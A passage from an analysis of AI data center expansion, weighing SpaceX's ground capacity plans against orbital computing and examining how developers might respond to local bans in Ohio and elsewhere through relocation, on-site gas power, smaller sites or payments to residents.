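
The target is ambitious for a company that had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September and had added only 0.3 gigawatts in the previous three months. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that meeting it would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone. But *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX already has 3.6 gigawatts under construction, and that the authors have identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity in total.

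SpaceX needs computing now and Starmind can't supply any yet, so this doesn't prove that Musk doubts the case for orbit. But SpaceX has the cheapest access to space and still expects to put its next 10 gigawatts on the ground, which suggests that satellites will add to ground data centers for years before they replace any. Blue Origin likewise described its own constellation to the FCC as "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure".

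### Other responses to local bans

The simplest response to local opposition is to build in another town. Developers have plenty of projects to choose from, since BloombergNEF added about 100 gigawatts to its list of planned American data centers in a year. Forethought cites an estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects by mid-2025. At van Berkel's construction cost of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that is only about 2 to 3 gigawatts. The 2026 votes will have raised the total, but it would have to be many times larger before developers ran out of places to build.

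Ohio still has room for more data centers. In May, S&P Global (2026) predicted that the grid power drawn by the state's data centers would rise more than 50% by the end of the year, to 5.3 gigawatts. The November bans may slow that growth, but they cover only a small part of the state.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* reports that Musk's proposed 10-gigawatt site in a Texas company town is up for approval in December. The town is unlikely to object, though the state's new governor might. The $24 billion price probably leaves out most of the chips, because it works out to $2.4 billion per gigawatt, about a ninth of Cape Fear Advisors' lowest estimate for SpaceX.

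A developer can also supply its own power, which avoids waits of up to five years for a grid connection and addresses the complaint about electricity bills. According to Forethought, Musk's company xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days and installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation there. But gas turbines are noisy and pollute the air, so they can make local opposition worse. They also have waiting lists of several years. Solar panels and batteries avoid the noise and fumes but need much more land.

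A national power shortage would strengthen the case for computing in orbit more than any number of local bans would. Utility Dive cites a Bank of America estimate that the country could need more than 230 gigawatts of new generating capacity in five years, while regulated utilities will add only about 93. Independent power companies and data centers with their own generators will fill part of that gap, but satellites could fill very little of it in that time.

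Developers could also build smaller data centers. A 24-megawatt data center is legal in the Ohio towns that set their limit at 25 megawatts, and 42 such data centers would total a gigawatt. Splitting the work among them would suit inference for the same reason satellites do, and they would also have fast fiber connections and technicians. Residents might respond by lowering the limit, as officials in Hollis did before their vote.

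Finally, a developer could offer residents more money. At a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, computing in orbit would cost about $59 billion more per gigawatt over five years than a ground data center on the grid. For the 800 megawatts proposed in Janesville, the difference is about $47 billion, or more than $700,000 for each of the city's roughly 66,000 residents. Even with launch at $100 per kilogram and satellites at less than half of today's price, the difference would be more than $50,000 per resident.
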